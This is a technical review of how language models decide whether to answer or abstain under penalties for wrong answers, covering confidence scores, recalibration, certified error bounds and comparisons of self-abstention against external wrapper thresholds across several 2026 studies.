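Verbalized confidence needs no access to token probabilities. The wrapper asks the model how likely its answer is to be correct, on a scale from 0 to 100, and reads the number. These numbers tend to cluster near the top of the scale. The final Tulu 3 gave a confidence of at least 90 for 99% of its answers. An operator who can see the token probabilities can recover some of the lost detail by averaging all the numbers from 0 to 100, each weighted by the probability that the model would write it. For Tulu 3, this average had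 an area under the ROC curve of 0.71.

The remaining method asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of tokens, and measures how far the answers agree. If 7 of 10 replies name George Eliot, 2 name Charlotte Brontë and 1 names Jane Austen, the simplest score is 0.7. Semantic entropy uses the whole distribution. It groups replies that mean the same thing and computes

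H = −Σ p log p,

where p is each group's share of the replies. Here H is 0.80, and it would be 0 if all ten agreed. Since a high entropy means low confidence, the wrapper releases answers below a cut-off instead of above one. A model that repeats the same mistake ten times also gets an entropy of 0.

| Score | Needs token probabilities? | Extra calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | Yes | None |
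| P(True) | Yes | One, or two with the options swapped |
| Verbalized confidence | No | None if the answer and number share a reply, otherwise one |
| Agreement among samples | No, if it only counts replies | Several (often about ten), plus a way to group the replies by meaning |

The extra calls can be worth paying for. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, tested scores on three models and three sets of factual questions, adjusting the cut-offs so that each score withheld the same number of answers. With log-probability, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong. With semantic entropy, 85% were. (Developers can also train a small classifier to predict correctness from the model's internal activations.)

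### Turning a score into a probability

None of these scores is guaranteed to match the probability that an answer is correct. To recalibrate one, an operator collects the model's answers to questions with known answers, grades them, and fits a function that maps the score to the observed frequency of correct answers.

Temperature scaling fits a single number T and divides the logits by it. For P(True), this replaces z with z/T. Any T above 1 pulls the scores towards 0.5, so with T = 3 a score of 0.9 becomes 0.68. Kadavath and colleagues found that one such adjustment largely fixed the calibration of models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between replies. Moon similarly found that, on multiple-choice questions, preference training raised the best-fitting temperature of OLMo 3 from 2.19 to 3.57 but barely changed how well its probabilities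 ranked correct answers above wrong ones, so the training had mostly made the probabilities more extreme.

Temperature scaling can't move a two-option score across 0.5, so it can't correct a score of 0.9 for answers that are right only 40% of the time. Logistic fitting, also called Platt scaling, can do this because it adds a shift. It computes 1/(1 + e^−(az + b)), where z is the log-odds of the original score and a and b are fitted to the labelled answers. With a = 0.5 and b = −1.5, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.40.

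Isotonic regression finds the function that never falls as the score rises and has the smallest squared error on the labelled answers, without assuming a particular curve. If five answers, in order of rising score, are wrong, correct, wrong, correct and correct, the second is correct but scores lower than the third, which is wrong. The method averages these two, so the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. It easily overfits a small sample, as it does here by assigning a probability of 1 based on only two answers. When fitting OLMo 3's P(True), Moon required at least 30 answers in each step of the function.

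Temperature scaling of a two-option score preserves the ranking exactly, as does logistic fitting with a positive a. Isotonic regression never reverses two answers, but it creates ties, like the two values of 0.5 in the example. (With more than two options, temperature scaling keeps the order of the options within a question but can change the order of the questions.)

None of the three methods can separate answers that share a score, and ties can be common. The SmolLM3 checkpoints gave a confidence of exactly 75 for 32% to 75% of the questions. At t = 0.75, a wrapper would withhold all of those answers if it releases only scores above the threshold, but release them all if it also accepts scores equal to it. If the scores differ slightly, say between 0.94 and 0.96, recalibration can widen the differences, but this helps only if the differences are related to correctness.

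### Setting the cut-off for a target error rate

If the score is calibrated and the penalty is known, the operator can use t as the cut-off. To meet a target error rate instead, the operator can search a labelled sample for a suitable cut-off, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did with photographs. In that case the score only has to rank answers well.

The observed error rate can understate the true one. If a wrapper releases 20 labelled answers and all are correct, its true error rate could still be 10%, because a wrapper with that rate would release 20 answers without an error about 12% of the time. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) therefore compute an upper confidence bound on the selective error at each cut-off. They choose the cut-off that releases the most answers while keeping the bound at or below the target.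 If no cut-off qualifies, the method reports that it can't certify the target.

One of their bounds, the Clopper–Pearson bound, is easy to work out when the sample contains no errors. If the true error rate is r, the chance that n released answers are all correct is (1 − r)^n. For 95% confidence, the bound is the r at which this chance falls to 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

An operator who fixed the cut-off in advance needs 59 released answers without an error to certify, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. With 58 error-free answers, the upper bound on the error rate is 5.03%, and with 59 it is 4.95%. If one answer is wrong, the operator needs 93 answers in total.

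| Target error rate | Released answers needed with no errors | With one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

These numbers are for released answers, so if the wrapper releases only a fifth of its answers, getting 59 released answers takes about 295 labelled questions. Dong and Shinnou also test a simpler formula, the Hoeffding bound, which would need 600 error-free answers for the 5% target.

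Trying several cut-offs takes more test answers, because one cut-off may look safe by luck. The standard correction divides the permitted 5% chance of certifying an unsafe cut-off among all the cut-offs tried. With 20 cut-offs, each gets 0.25%, and certifying one takes 117 error-free answers instead of 59.

Dong and Shinnou's main theorem includes this correction, but the algorithm in their experiments doesn't. They justify the omission by appealing to fixed-sequence testing, which checks cut-offs in a set order and stops at the first failure. The published algorithm instead checks every observed score and keeps the last one that passes, so the theorem doesn't cover the procedure that produced the results.

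With the Clopper–Pearson bound, Qwen2.5-7B had an average selective error of 9.1% for a 10% target across 100 random splits of the TriviaQA data, with 83% coverage. For a 5% target, the average error was 3.7%, but coverage fell to 39% and the method found no acceptable cut-off in 4 splits. With the Hoeffding bound, the method failed at the 5% target in all 100 splits.

Weaker models show a limit of such guarantees. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, Vicuna-13B got 35% of all questions wrong, and the Clopper–Pearson version could certify a 5% error rate in only 14 of 100 splits. In those 14, the average error on new questions was 5.5%, above the target. The theorem limits how often the method returns an unsafe cut-off across all splits, including those in which it returns none, so most of the cut-offs it does return could still be unsafe. When the method rarely finds a cut-off,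 the ones it finds may result from lucky samples.

### What conformal abstention guarantees

Conformal prediction methods use a labelled sample to give guarantees without assuming a particular distribution of the data. Many return a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. Conformal abstention returns one answer or none, and typically limits the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly (coverage × selective error).

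When coverage is low, the error rate over all questions is much lower than the selective error, which is the error rate over answered questions. If a system answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong, it has answered only 5% of all questions wrongly. It meets a 5% conformal target, but a user who receives an answer has a 50% chance that it is wrong. An operator can also meet the conformal target by withholding answers at random, which doesn't lower the selective error on average.

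The weaker promise needs fewer labels. In a common version, conformal risk control, the operator picks the loosest cut-off for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ target,

where n is the number of labelled questions and k is the number that the wrapper answers wrongly. With 19 questions and no released errors, the left side is 1/20, which already meets a 5% target. Here n includes the questions on which the wrapper abstains. The guarantee is also an average over possible labelled samples, so a particular sample can lead to a worse rate, whereas a 95% confidence bound limits how often that happens.

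The selective error is the quantity to control if an operator wants users to be able to trust the answers they see. The conformal bound fits better if the operator wants to limit the total number of wrong answers the service sends out for a given number of questions.

### Too few labels and different questions

Moon measured how many labels a wrapper needs, using isotonic regression and P(True) scores from the final OLMo 3 7B. The labelled questions all came from TriviaQA, but half of the test questions came from PopQA. The scores below are on the U scale.

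| Labelled answers | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|
| None (raw P(True)) | −0.887 |
| 100 | −0.042 |
| 200 | +0.023 |
| 2,540 | +0.036 |

The first 100 labels remove almost all of the loss, but the wrapper still scores below a system that never answers, which scores zero. Its score rises above zero between 100 and 200 labels, and another 2,340 labels improve it little. Even with all the labels, the wrapper releases only 10% of the answers, and about 16% of those it releases are wrong.

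A stricter threshold needs more data. At t = 0.9, the same wrapper with all 2,540 labels scored −0.016. It released 14 of 1,000 answers, and the score implies that 11 were correct and 3 wrong, since (11 − 9 × 3)/1,000 = −0.016. Few labelled answers can guide a decision at this level, since only 3.3% of the questions in Moon's training set had a recalibrated score above 0.9.

Moon found that a wrapper calibrated on TriviaQA answered too often on PopQA, and the mismatch between the two datasets may have contributed. Recalibration and certified cut-offs both assume that new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones, and that the model and its settings stay the same. Changing the mix of subjects can be enough to break the first assumption. When Asaria and colleagues divided subjects into four groups by popularity, Llama 3.1 8B answered wrongly 89% of the time in the worst group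 and 32% in the best. A cut-off chosen on famous subjects can therefore let through too many wrong answers on obscure ones.

A guarantee also depends on how accurately the labelled answers were graded. For TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference answer reached 0.6. Their bound therefore applies to the rate of answers that score below 0.6, which will differ from the rate of false answers if some with a wrong name or date still reach 0.6. For a 1% target, grading mistakes on 2% or 3% of the answers could matter more than the choice of bound.

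### A score for all thresholds at once

U measures a wrapper at one threshold, but an operator who doesn't yet know the penalty may want to know how useful a confidence score is across all thresholds. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) propose the Behavioral Alignment Score in *BAS*. It is the average U of a wrapper that uses the raw score as a probability, weighting all thresholds from 0 to 1 equally.

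An answer with confidence s passes every threshold up to s. If it is correct, it earns 1 point at each of them, and the average is s. If it is wrong, it loses t/(1 − t) at each, which averages to

−∫₀ˢ t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s).

The loss for a wrong answer is 0.19 at a confidence of 0.5, 1.40 at 0.9 and 3.62 at 0.99. It would be infinite at a confidence of 1, so the researchers cap confidence at 0.9999, where the loss is 8.2. A few very confident errors can therefore dominate the result.

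The expected score is highest when the reported confidence s equals p, the true probability that the answer is correct. The expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), and its slope with respect to s is (p − s)/(1 − s), which is positive when s is below p and negative when s is above it.

On SimpleQA, all twelve models in the study scored below zero with verbalized confidence. The models, which include GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3, were much less capable than the best models by late 2026. Llama 3.3 70B and a medium-sized Mistral model had nearly the same average calibration error, at 68% and 69%, and ranked their answers about equally well. But Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%.

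Llama's score rose to −0.25 when it was asked for three candidate answers, each with a probability, and only the most probable was kept. The accuracy and ranking of the answers hardly changed, so the gain came from less extreme probabilities. Recalibrating with isotonic regression brought the scores of five models to about zero or slightly above. The last column of the table, calculated from the published accuracies, gives the score each model would get if a wrapper ignored its stated confidence and used the model's overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer.

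| Model on SimpleQA | Accuracy | Raw confidence | After recalibration | Same confidence for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12.0% | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 19.6% | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Recalibration prevented very large losses, but none of the recalibrated scores is clearly better than the constant. A model that perfectly separated its correct answers from its incorrect ones would get a score equal to its accuracy, which is 0.194 for Llama. The stated confidence on these questions was such a poor indicator of which answers were correct that the wrapper gained almost nothing from using it.

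The Behavioral Alignment Score combines the accuracy of a model's answers with the quality of its confidence, so a high score can come from accuracy alone. Even a positive score therefore needs to be compared with the score the model would get if every answer had the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. GPT-4o scored 0.70 on MedQA, where it was right 91.3% of the time, and assigning 91.3% confidence to every answer would also have scored 0.70.

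Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues also varied the number of labels for GPT-oss-120B. Its recalibrated score was −0.072 with 10 labels, −0.016 with 25 and about zero with 50, and it stayed near zero with up to 1,000. They conclude that small labelled samples bring most of the benefit, which is true of avoiding losses. When a model is right on 12% of questions, 50 labels are enough to show that nearly all its confidence figures are far too high. Scoring above zero requires finding the few answers worth releasing, and even 1,000 labels didn't make that possible with this model's stated confidence.

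## How to compare the two: how many questions are answered, and which

At a penalty of 3, a wrapper might average 0.24 points per question and a self-abstaining model 0.06. The model may have scored lower because it answered too many questions or too few, or because it answered the right number but chose the wrong ones. To tell these apart, we also need the wrapper's score when it must answer exactly as many questions as the model did.

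### Splitting the difference

Call the wrapper's utility at the stated threshold U_ext(t), the model's utility U_self, and the number of questions the model answered k. To find the wrapper's utility at the model's coverage, U_ext(k), rank the questions by the wrapper's confidence score and release the top k answers, whatever the threshold. This is a comparison at matched coverage. Adding and subtracting U_ext(k) splits the difference in two:

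U_ext(t) − U_self = [U_ext(t) − U_ext(k)] + [U_ext(k) − U_self].

The first bracket is the coverage loss, which comes from answering too many or too few questions. The second is the selection loss, which comes from choosing the wrong questions to answer.

This example has 100 questions and a penalty of 3, so t = 0.75. The model's answer has a 0.9 chance of being correct on 40 questions, 0.6 on 30 and 0.2 on the other 30. The wrapper's score is calibrated and equals these probabilities. The table shows expected points over all 100 questions, so dividing by 100 gives U.

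| Policy | Answers at q = 0.9 / 0.6 / 0.2 | Points | Coverage loss | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper at t = 0.75 | 40 / 0 / 0 | +24 | – | – |
| Model A | 40 / 30 / 0 | +6 | 18 | 0 |
| Model B | 16 / 12 / 12 | −24 | 0 | 48 |
| Model C | 28 / 21 / 21 | −42 | 18 | 48 |
| Answer everything | 40 / 30 / 30 | −60 | 84 | 0 |
| Always-abstain | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 |

Model A answers the best 70 questions and earns 6 points. The wrapper would also earn 6 points if it answered only its top 70, so A's choice of questions is as good as the wrapper's. The wrapper scores lower only because it also answers the 30 middling questions, each with an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6.

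Model B answers 40 questions, as the wrapper does, but it answers 40% of each group, which is what choosing questions at random would give on average. It gets 24 right, while the wrapper gets 36. At equal coverage, replacing a wrong answer with a correct one adds 1 + L points, so B scores 12 × 4 = 48 points lower than the wrapper. Model C makes both mistakes.

More caution could raise A's score to +24, but it would do little for B. If B skipped half of its 40 questions at random, it would score −12, and it would reach 0 only by skipping all 40.

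A large difference in coverage can make little difference to the score. If the middle group had a q of 0.74 instead of 0.6, Model A would still answer 30 questions too many but would lose only 1.2 points. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also measures losses in payoffs when people decide whether to follow an AI system's advice. It compares each person with two rational decision-makers. One follows the AI as often as is best, and the other follows it as often as the person did but picks the best cases. The difference between their payoffs is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. The rest of the person's loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

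Neither loss can be negative in that framework, because the rational decision-maker does as well as anyone could with the information. A wrapper may do worse, so a loss measured against it can be negative. Suppose its score is overconfident and puts the middle group at 0.8, so that it releases 70 answers and earns 6 points. A model that answers 25 questions from the top group and 15 from the middle one also earns 6, so the two policies tie. The coverage loss is 6 − 24 = −18, because the wrapper answers too many questions and the model's coverage is better. The selection loss is 24 − 6 = 18, because the model chooses badly which questions to answer.

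Recalibration would correct the wrapper's cut-off but not its ranking. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define ranking error as the accuracy a classifier loses at a given coverage by accepting the wrong cases. They find that recalibration does little to reduce this error if it preserves the order of the scores. Such recalibration can change U_ext(t), but it can change U_ext(k) only if it creates ties. Any benefit to the wrapper therefore shows up in the coverage loss.

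A selection loss of zero means only that the model's selection was as good as one based on the wrapper's score, which may be a poor score. Rabanser and Papernot use a stricter benchmark, an oracle that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. In the example, the oracle would release the 60 correct answers and earn 60 points, 36 more than the wrapper. Ranking by q could not match this, because the 4 wrong answers in the top group have the same q as the 36 correct ones.

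The split uses the wrapper's ranking because an analyst can cut it at any coverage, but can't tell from a model's decisions which questions it would have added or dropped at a different coverage. If 10 places remain at the cut and 30 questions tie for them, Moon uses the average result of filling the places at random.

### Scoring decisions against stated confidence

Wang and colleagues use two measures that compare a model's decisions with its stated confidence c, without using the correct answers. One of them, policy consistency, is the share of questions on which the model follows the rule of answering if c is at least the threshold t and abstaining otherwise.

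Normalized regret also takes into account how far c is from t. If c were the true probability that the answer is correct, answering would have an expected score of c − L(1 − c), which equals (1 + L)(c − t). A model that answers when c is below t, or abstains when c is above t, would therefore score an expected (1 + L)|c − t| points less than if it had followed the rule. Normalized regret divides this loss by 1 + L, which leaves |c − t|, and averages the result over all questions, counting 0 wherever the model follows the rule.

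When confidence is calibrated, the expected utility lost per question is the normalized regret multiplied by 1 + L. If Model A states its true q, it breaks the rule by 0.15 on each of 30 questions, so its mean normalized regret over all 100 questions is 0.045. Multiplying that by 1 + L, which is 4 here, gives a loss of 0.18 per question, or the 18 points in the table above.

Now suppose each model makes the same decisions but states 0.95 for every question.

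| Policy | Points | Consistency, c = q | Regret, c = q | Consistency, c = 0.95 | Regret, c = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the best 40 | +24 | 100% | 0 | 40% | 0.12 |
| Model A | +6 | 70% | 0.045 | 70% | 0.06 |
| Model B | −24 | 52% | 0.12 | 40% | 0.12 |
| Answer everything | −60 | 40% | 0.21 | 100% | 0 |
| Always-abstain | 0 | 60% | 0.06 | 0% | 0.20 |

When c is always 0.95, the policy that loses 60 points scores perfectly on both measures, while the best policy scores the same as Model B, which chooses at random.

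Real models come close to this. Moon found that, at t = 0.75, the final Tulu 3's decisions agreed with its stated confidence on 96% of questions, yet its U was −0.48. It nearly always stated high confidence and nearly always answered.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The table shows results for four of them, averaged over penalties of 10 and above, which correspond to thresholds of at least 0.91. Utility is U divided by 1 + L.

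| Model | Mean stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalized regret | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 62% | 0.117 | −0.775 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 0.94 | 49% | 0.025 | −0.790 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19% | 0.368 | −0.688 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 0.76 | 12% | 0.174 | −0.610 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most consistent of the ten models and DeepSeek-V3.2 the least, but DeepSeek lost less. Similarly, Qwen3-Next had the lowest regret and GPT-5-nano the highest, but GPT-5-nano had higher utility. Qwen3-Next's confidence was typically so close to the threshold that answering looked like a small mistake at worst, but it differed from the model's actual accuracy by 0.82 on average. GPT-5-nano's confidence was lower and closer to its actual accuracy, with an average error of 0.48, but the lower confidence made its decision to answer look much worse.

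Wang and colleagues note that their regret metric depends on stated confidence, and they also report utility. Policy consistency and normalized regret can show that a model's decisions conflict with its stated confidence, but they can't show how good those decisions are unless that confidence is calibrated.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The split assumes that both policies choose among the same answers. But the wrapper's answers usually come from a prompt that forbids abstention, while the self-abstaining model's prompt states the penalty. A model may answer the same question differently under the two prompts, and the selection loss then includes any resulting difference in accuracy.

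One remedy is to take only the decision to answer or abstain from the penalty prompt, and to grade the answer from the no-abstention prompt. For OLMo 3.1 32B at t = 0.75, Moon's results convert to a U of −0.06 for the model's actual replies, which is worse than always abstaining, and +0.11 for the same decisions scored with the no-abstention answers, which is better. Averaged over the 12 smaller checkpoints, the two ways of scoring almost agree. A study should report both, because scoring the actual replies measures what a user would get, while scoring a common set of answers isolates the decision.

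Models that change their answers between prompts can also distort a comparison at matched coverage. Moon compared the models' abstentions with those that P(True) would have produced. The share of abstentions that withheld a correct answer was 6.8 percentage points higher for the models. The difference was only 1.3 points on questions where the answer stayed the same between prompts, but 14.8 points when each answered question was scored by the reply the model actually gave.

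Both policies also need the same grader, and its mistakes matter more as the penalty rises. Changing one grade from wrong to correct adds 1 + L points, where L is the penalty, so it adds 4 points when L is 3 and 10 when L is 9. Moon estimates that changing the grades of two or three of the 500 replies per checkpoint would erase the wrapper's average advantage at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9.

Terven and colleagues graded answers by matching them against a list of accepted ones. A reviewer then checked 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and judged that 40 of the answers marked wrong were correct. The sample deliberately mixed kinds of cases, so it doesn't give an overall error rate, but it shows that exact matching can reject many valid answers.

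Evasive replies also need a fixed rule for whether they count as answers or abstentions. For 1,000 replies from the final OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, the language-model grader counted 143 as abstentions that a rule based on the first sentence counted as answers, and it counted 64 as answers that the rule counted as abstentions. U was −0.23 with the grader's coding and −0.54 with the first-sentence rule. Moon attributes 0.27 of the 0.31 difference to the coding. The rest arose because the second score used the answers from the no-abstention prompt. The coding also determines k, so it changes the wrapper's score at matched coverage.

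The remaining source of unfairness is that a recalibrated wrapper is fitted using labels (graded answers) that the self-abstaining model doesn't use. If the wrapper does better, the labels may be the reason. Labels from the test set give it a further advantage because they reflect how hard those particular questions are, even if each question is scored by a fit that excludes its own label.

If one method uses labeled data, a fair test gives the other method the same labels. Moon did this in one comparison by using the labels to decide whether each model should use the first of two prompt formats, use the second, or always abstain. Terven and colleagues trained a wrapper's scoring model on 8,000 graded answers. As a control, they used the same labels to refit the original P(True) score, without training a new scorer. The control did no better than the original wrapper, so the labels alone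 could not explain the trained scorer's advantage.

### Why every table needs always-abstain and matched coverage

If a results table has no row for always abstaining, a smaller loss can look like a success. When Terven and colleagues tested their wrappers on a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the trained scorer raised the mean score from −0.031 to −0.012, which is still below the 0 that never answering would have scored.

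Medical researchers use the same kind of baseline when they evaluate diagnostic tests. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. For him, missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The net benefit of a test at a threshold p is

true positives/n − (false positives/n) × p/(1 − p),

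where n is the number of patients. With correct answers as true positives and wrong answers as false positives, this is U. Researchers plot net benefit across a range of thresholds, beside the results of treating everyone and treating no one. Treating no one always has a net benefit of 0, like always-abstain. Treating everyone corresponds to answering every question, which is also worth a row at low thresholds. In the example with 100 questions, 60% of the answers are correct, so answering everything beats always abstaining at any threshold below 0.6.

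A negative U doesn't show whether a model answered too many questions or chose the wrong ones to answer. The matched-coverage row separates these. It measures nothing when a model answers every question or none, because the model hasn't chosen between questions, and it is unreliable when a policy releases only a few answers. At t = 0.85, the original wrapper in Terven and colleagues' study released answers to only 2 of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. In the comparison with P(True), Moon therefore used only thresholds at which a model gave at least 20 answers and 20 abstentions.

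## What direct comparisons have found

Three studies from 2026 tried self-abstention and an external method on the same questions. Wang and colleagues published theirs in January, Kalai and colleagues in April, and Dongsun Moon, with *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, in November. The newest model in these studies is Google's Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025. Moon's comparison figures for frontier models come from Kalai and colleagues, who collected them in February 2026.

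Newer models are more accurate, and a more accurate model loses less by answering everything. Repeating these tests in late 2026 would therefore probably show smaller losses than those reported here, even if models had become no better at following a threshold. But at a penalty of 9, a model that answers everything must be more than 90% accurate to make up for ignoring the rule.

### Ten models that kept answering

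Wang and colleagues told ten models how many points they would get for a correct answer, a wrong answer and the reply "ABSTAIN". The penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 0.1 to 100, which corresponds to confidence thresholds from 0.09 to 0.99 that the models had to work out themselves. The prompt also asked for the model's best answer and a numerical confidence. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (128 questions), GSM8K (128 school-level maths problems) and GPQA Diamond, a selection of GPQA's graduate-level science questions.

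The models hardly changed how often they abstained when the penalty for a wrong answer changed. At a penalty of 100, where answering is worthwhile only with a 99% chance of being correct, they still answered almost everything. Their stated confidence also hardly changed. This is appropriate for a wrapper that applies a threshold to that confidence, because the chance that an answer is correct doesn't depend on the penalty.

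The wrapper reused the same replies without recalibrating anything. It released an answer if the stated confidence reached t and otherwise abstained. Because both policies worked from the same answers, the difference in their scores can't be explained by the model answering differently under two prompts.

The table gives mean utility divided by 1 + L, for penalties of 10 and above.

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam: own decisions | With wrapper | GPQA: own decisions | With wrapper | GSM8K: own decisions | With wrapper |
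|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | −0.063 | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.775 | −0.462 | −0.149 | −0.058 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.181 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.022 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | −0.274 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.853 | −0.169 | −0.289 | −0.019 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.842 | −0.185 | −0.288 | −0.020 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
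| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.795 | −0.115 | −0.178 | −0.001 | 0.001 | 0.018 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | −0.610 | −0.033 | −0.107 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| Gemma 3n | −0.862 | −0.295 | −0.590 | −0.152 | −0.106 | −0.099 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | −0.790 | −0.369 | −0.262 | −0.030 | 0.011 | 0.020 |

At these penalties, a negative score is close to minus the share of questions answered wrongly. GPT-4.1-mini's score of −0.853, for example, means it answered at least 85% of the questions wrongly. Positive scores are always small, because even a perfect model would get only 1/(1 + L), which is 0.09 at a penalty of 10 and 0.01 at 100.

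On Humanity's Last Exam, the wrapper raised every model's score, by 0.31 to 0.69. For GPT-5-nano, the gain was equivalent to withholding about 90 wrong answers out of 128. All ten scores were still below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher than any of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst with the wrapper because it stated very high confidence in many wrong answers, and the wrapper still released wrong answers to at least 46% of the questions.

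Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often estimate their uncertainty accurately but fail to act on it. The gains on Humanity's Last Exam are weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because withholding answers at random also brings a very negative score closer to zero. Releasing a random fifth of GPT-4.1-mini's answers would raise its score from −0.853 to −0.171, almost exactly what the wrapper achieved.

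The study makes no comparison at matched coverage, but it reports how well stated confidence ranks the answers. The measure discards answers from least to most confident and averages the accuracy of the remaining answers over all possible cut-offs. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, this average would equal the model's overall accuracy. For GPT-4.1-mini, the average is 4.9%. The model's mean confidence was 90.7% and its calibration error was 84.1%. Calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so overall accuracy was at least 6.6%. Because the average is below that, ranking this model's answers by stated confidence was no better than ranking them at random.

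By the same calculation, ranking by confidence could have added at most six percentage points for five other models: DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking, Gemma 3n, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Next. For the remaining four, the limit is between 14 and 18 points. Most of the wrapper's gain on this exam therefore came from answering fewer questions, and much less from choosing which ones to answer.

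The evidence for the wrapper is stronger on GPQA. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking all moved from clearly negative scores to slightly positive ones, which random withholding can't do. These three models and GPT-5-nano had calibration errors of 7 to 9 percentage points, while the other six had errors of 13 to 51 points and stayed below zero. GPT-5-nano scored 0.000 because its stated confidence, 0.68 on average, was so rarely above 0.9 that the wrapper released almost none of its answers.

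On GSM8K, nine of the ten models scored above zero without the wrapper because they answered nearly every question and were nearly always right. The wrapper's gains there were equivalent to at most two or three fewer wrong answers per 128 questions. GPT-5-nano's score fell from 0.005 to 0.002. Its stated confidence averaged 0.81 even though its answers were almost always correct, so the wrapper withheld most of them. A few labelled answers would have been enough to correct this underconfidence.

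Wang and colleagues also tested a prompt that told the models to use their confidence to decide, and to reply "ABSTAIN" if they were not confident enough. Abstention, regret and consistency with stated confidence barely changed, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the models' deep-seated tendency to answer. But this prompt still asked for a best answer and left the models to convert the penalty into a threshold, so the wording could still be a cause.

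### Four frontier models that did respond

Kalai and colleagues had more success with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, both with no scoring rule and with the open rubric at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. In every case but one, the models abstained more at a higher threshold.

They also tested a consistency check. The model answers the same question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two replies agree. A program returns the first reply if they do and "I don't know" otherwise. The table shows the scores at a penalty of 1.

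| Model | Rule stated | Rule stated, with check | Check, no rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

When the prompt stated the rule, the check raised every model's score, including at penalties of 3 and 9. But the check is only partly an external threshold, because a program withholds the answer but the model decides whether the two replies agree. That decision is yes or no, so an operator has no cut-off to raise when the penalty increases. When the prompt states the rule, the replies may also already be abstentions, which mixes the model's own decision to abstain with the check.

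The last column avoids the mixing, because the model never hears about a penalty. It can be extended to higher penalties with a little arithmetic. For a fixed set of replies, the scores at penalties of 0 and 1 reveal the shares of correct and wrong answers, so the score at any other penalty is

U at penalty L = L × (U at penalty 1) − (L − 1) × (U at penalty 0).

With no rule stated, GPT-5 scored 0.49 at a penalty of 0 and 0.05 at a penalty of 1, so it was wrong on 44% of the questions. The same replies would score 3 × 0.05 − 2 × 0.49 = −0.83 at a penalty of 3. The "rule stated" columns below show published scores, and the others come from this formula.

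| Model | L = 3: no rule | Rule stated | Check, no rule | L = 9: no rule | Rule stated | Check, no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.13 | −0.05 | 0.34 | −1.8 | −1.50 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5 | −0.83 | −0.31 | 0.00 | −3.5 | −1.34 | −0.8 |
| Grok 4 | −0.92 | −0.17 | −0.09 | −3.7 | −1.19 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.53 | −0.20 | −0.26 | −2.3 | −1.01 | −1.5 |

Stating the rule helped all four models, GPT-5 and Grok 4 the most. At a penalty of 9, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to between 15% and 20% of the questions, down from 44% with no rule. That is a large improvement, but the error rate is well above what the rule allows. Even if GPT-5 still answered half of all the questions correctly, getting more than 5.6% of all the questions wrong would give it a lower score than always abstaining.

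The models also showed some skill in choosing what to skip. At a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Random abstention would have lowered both scores, because they were already positive.

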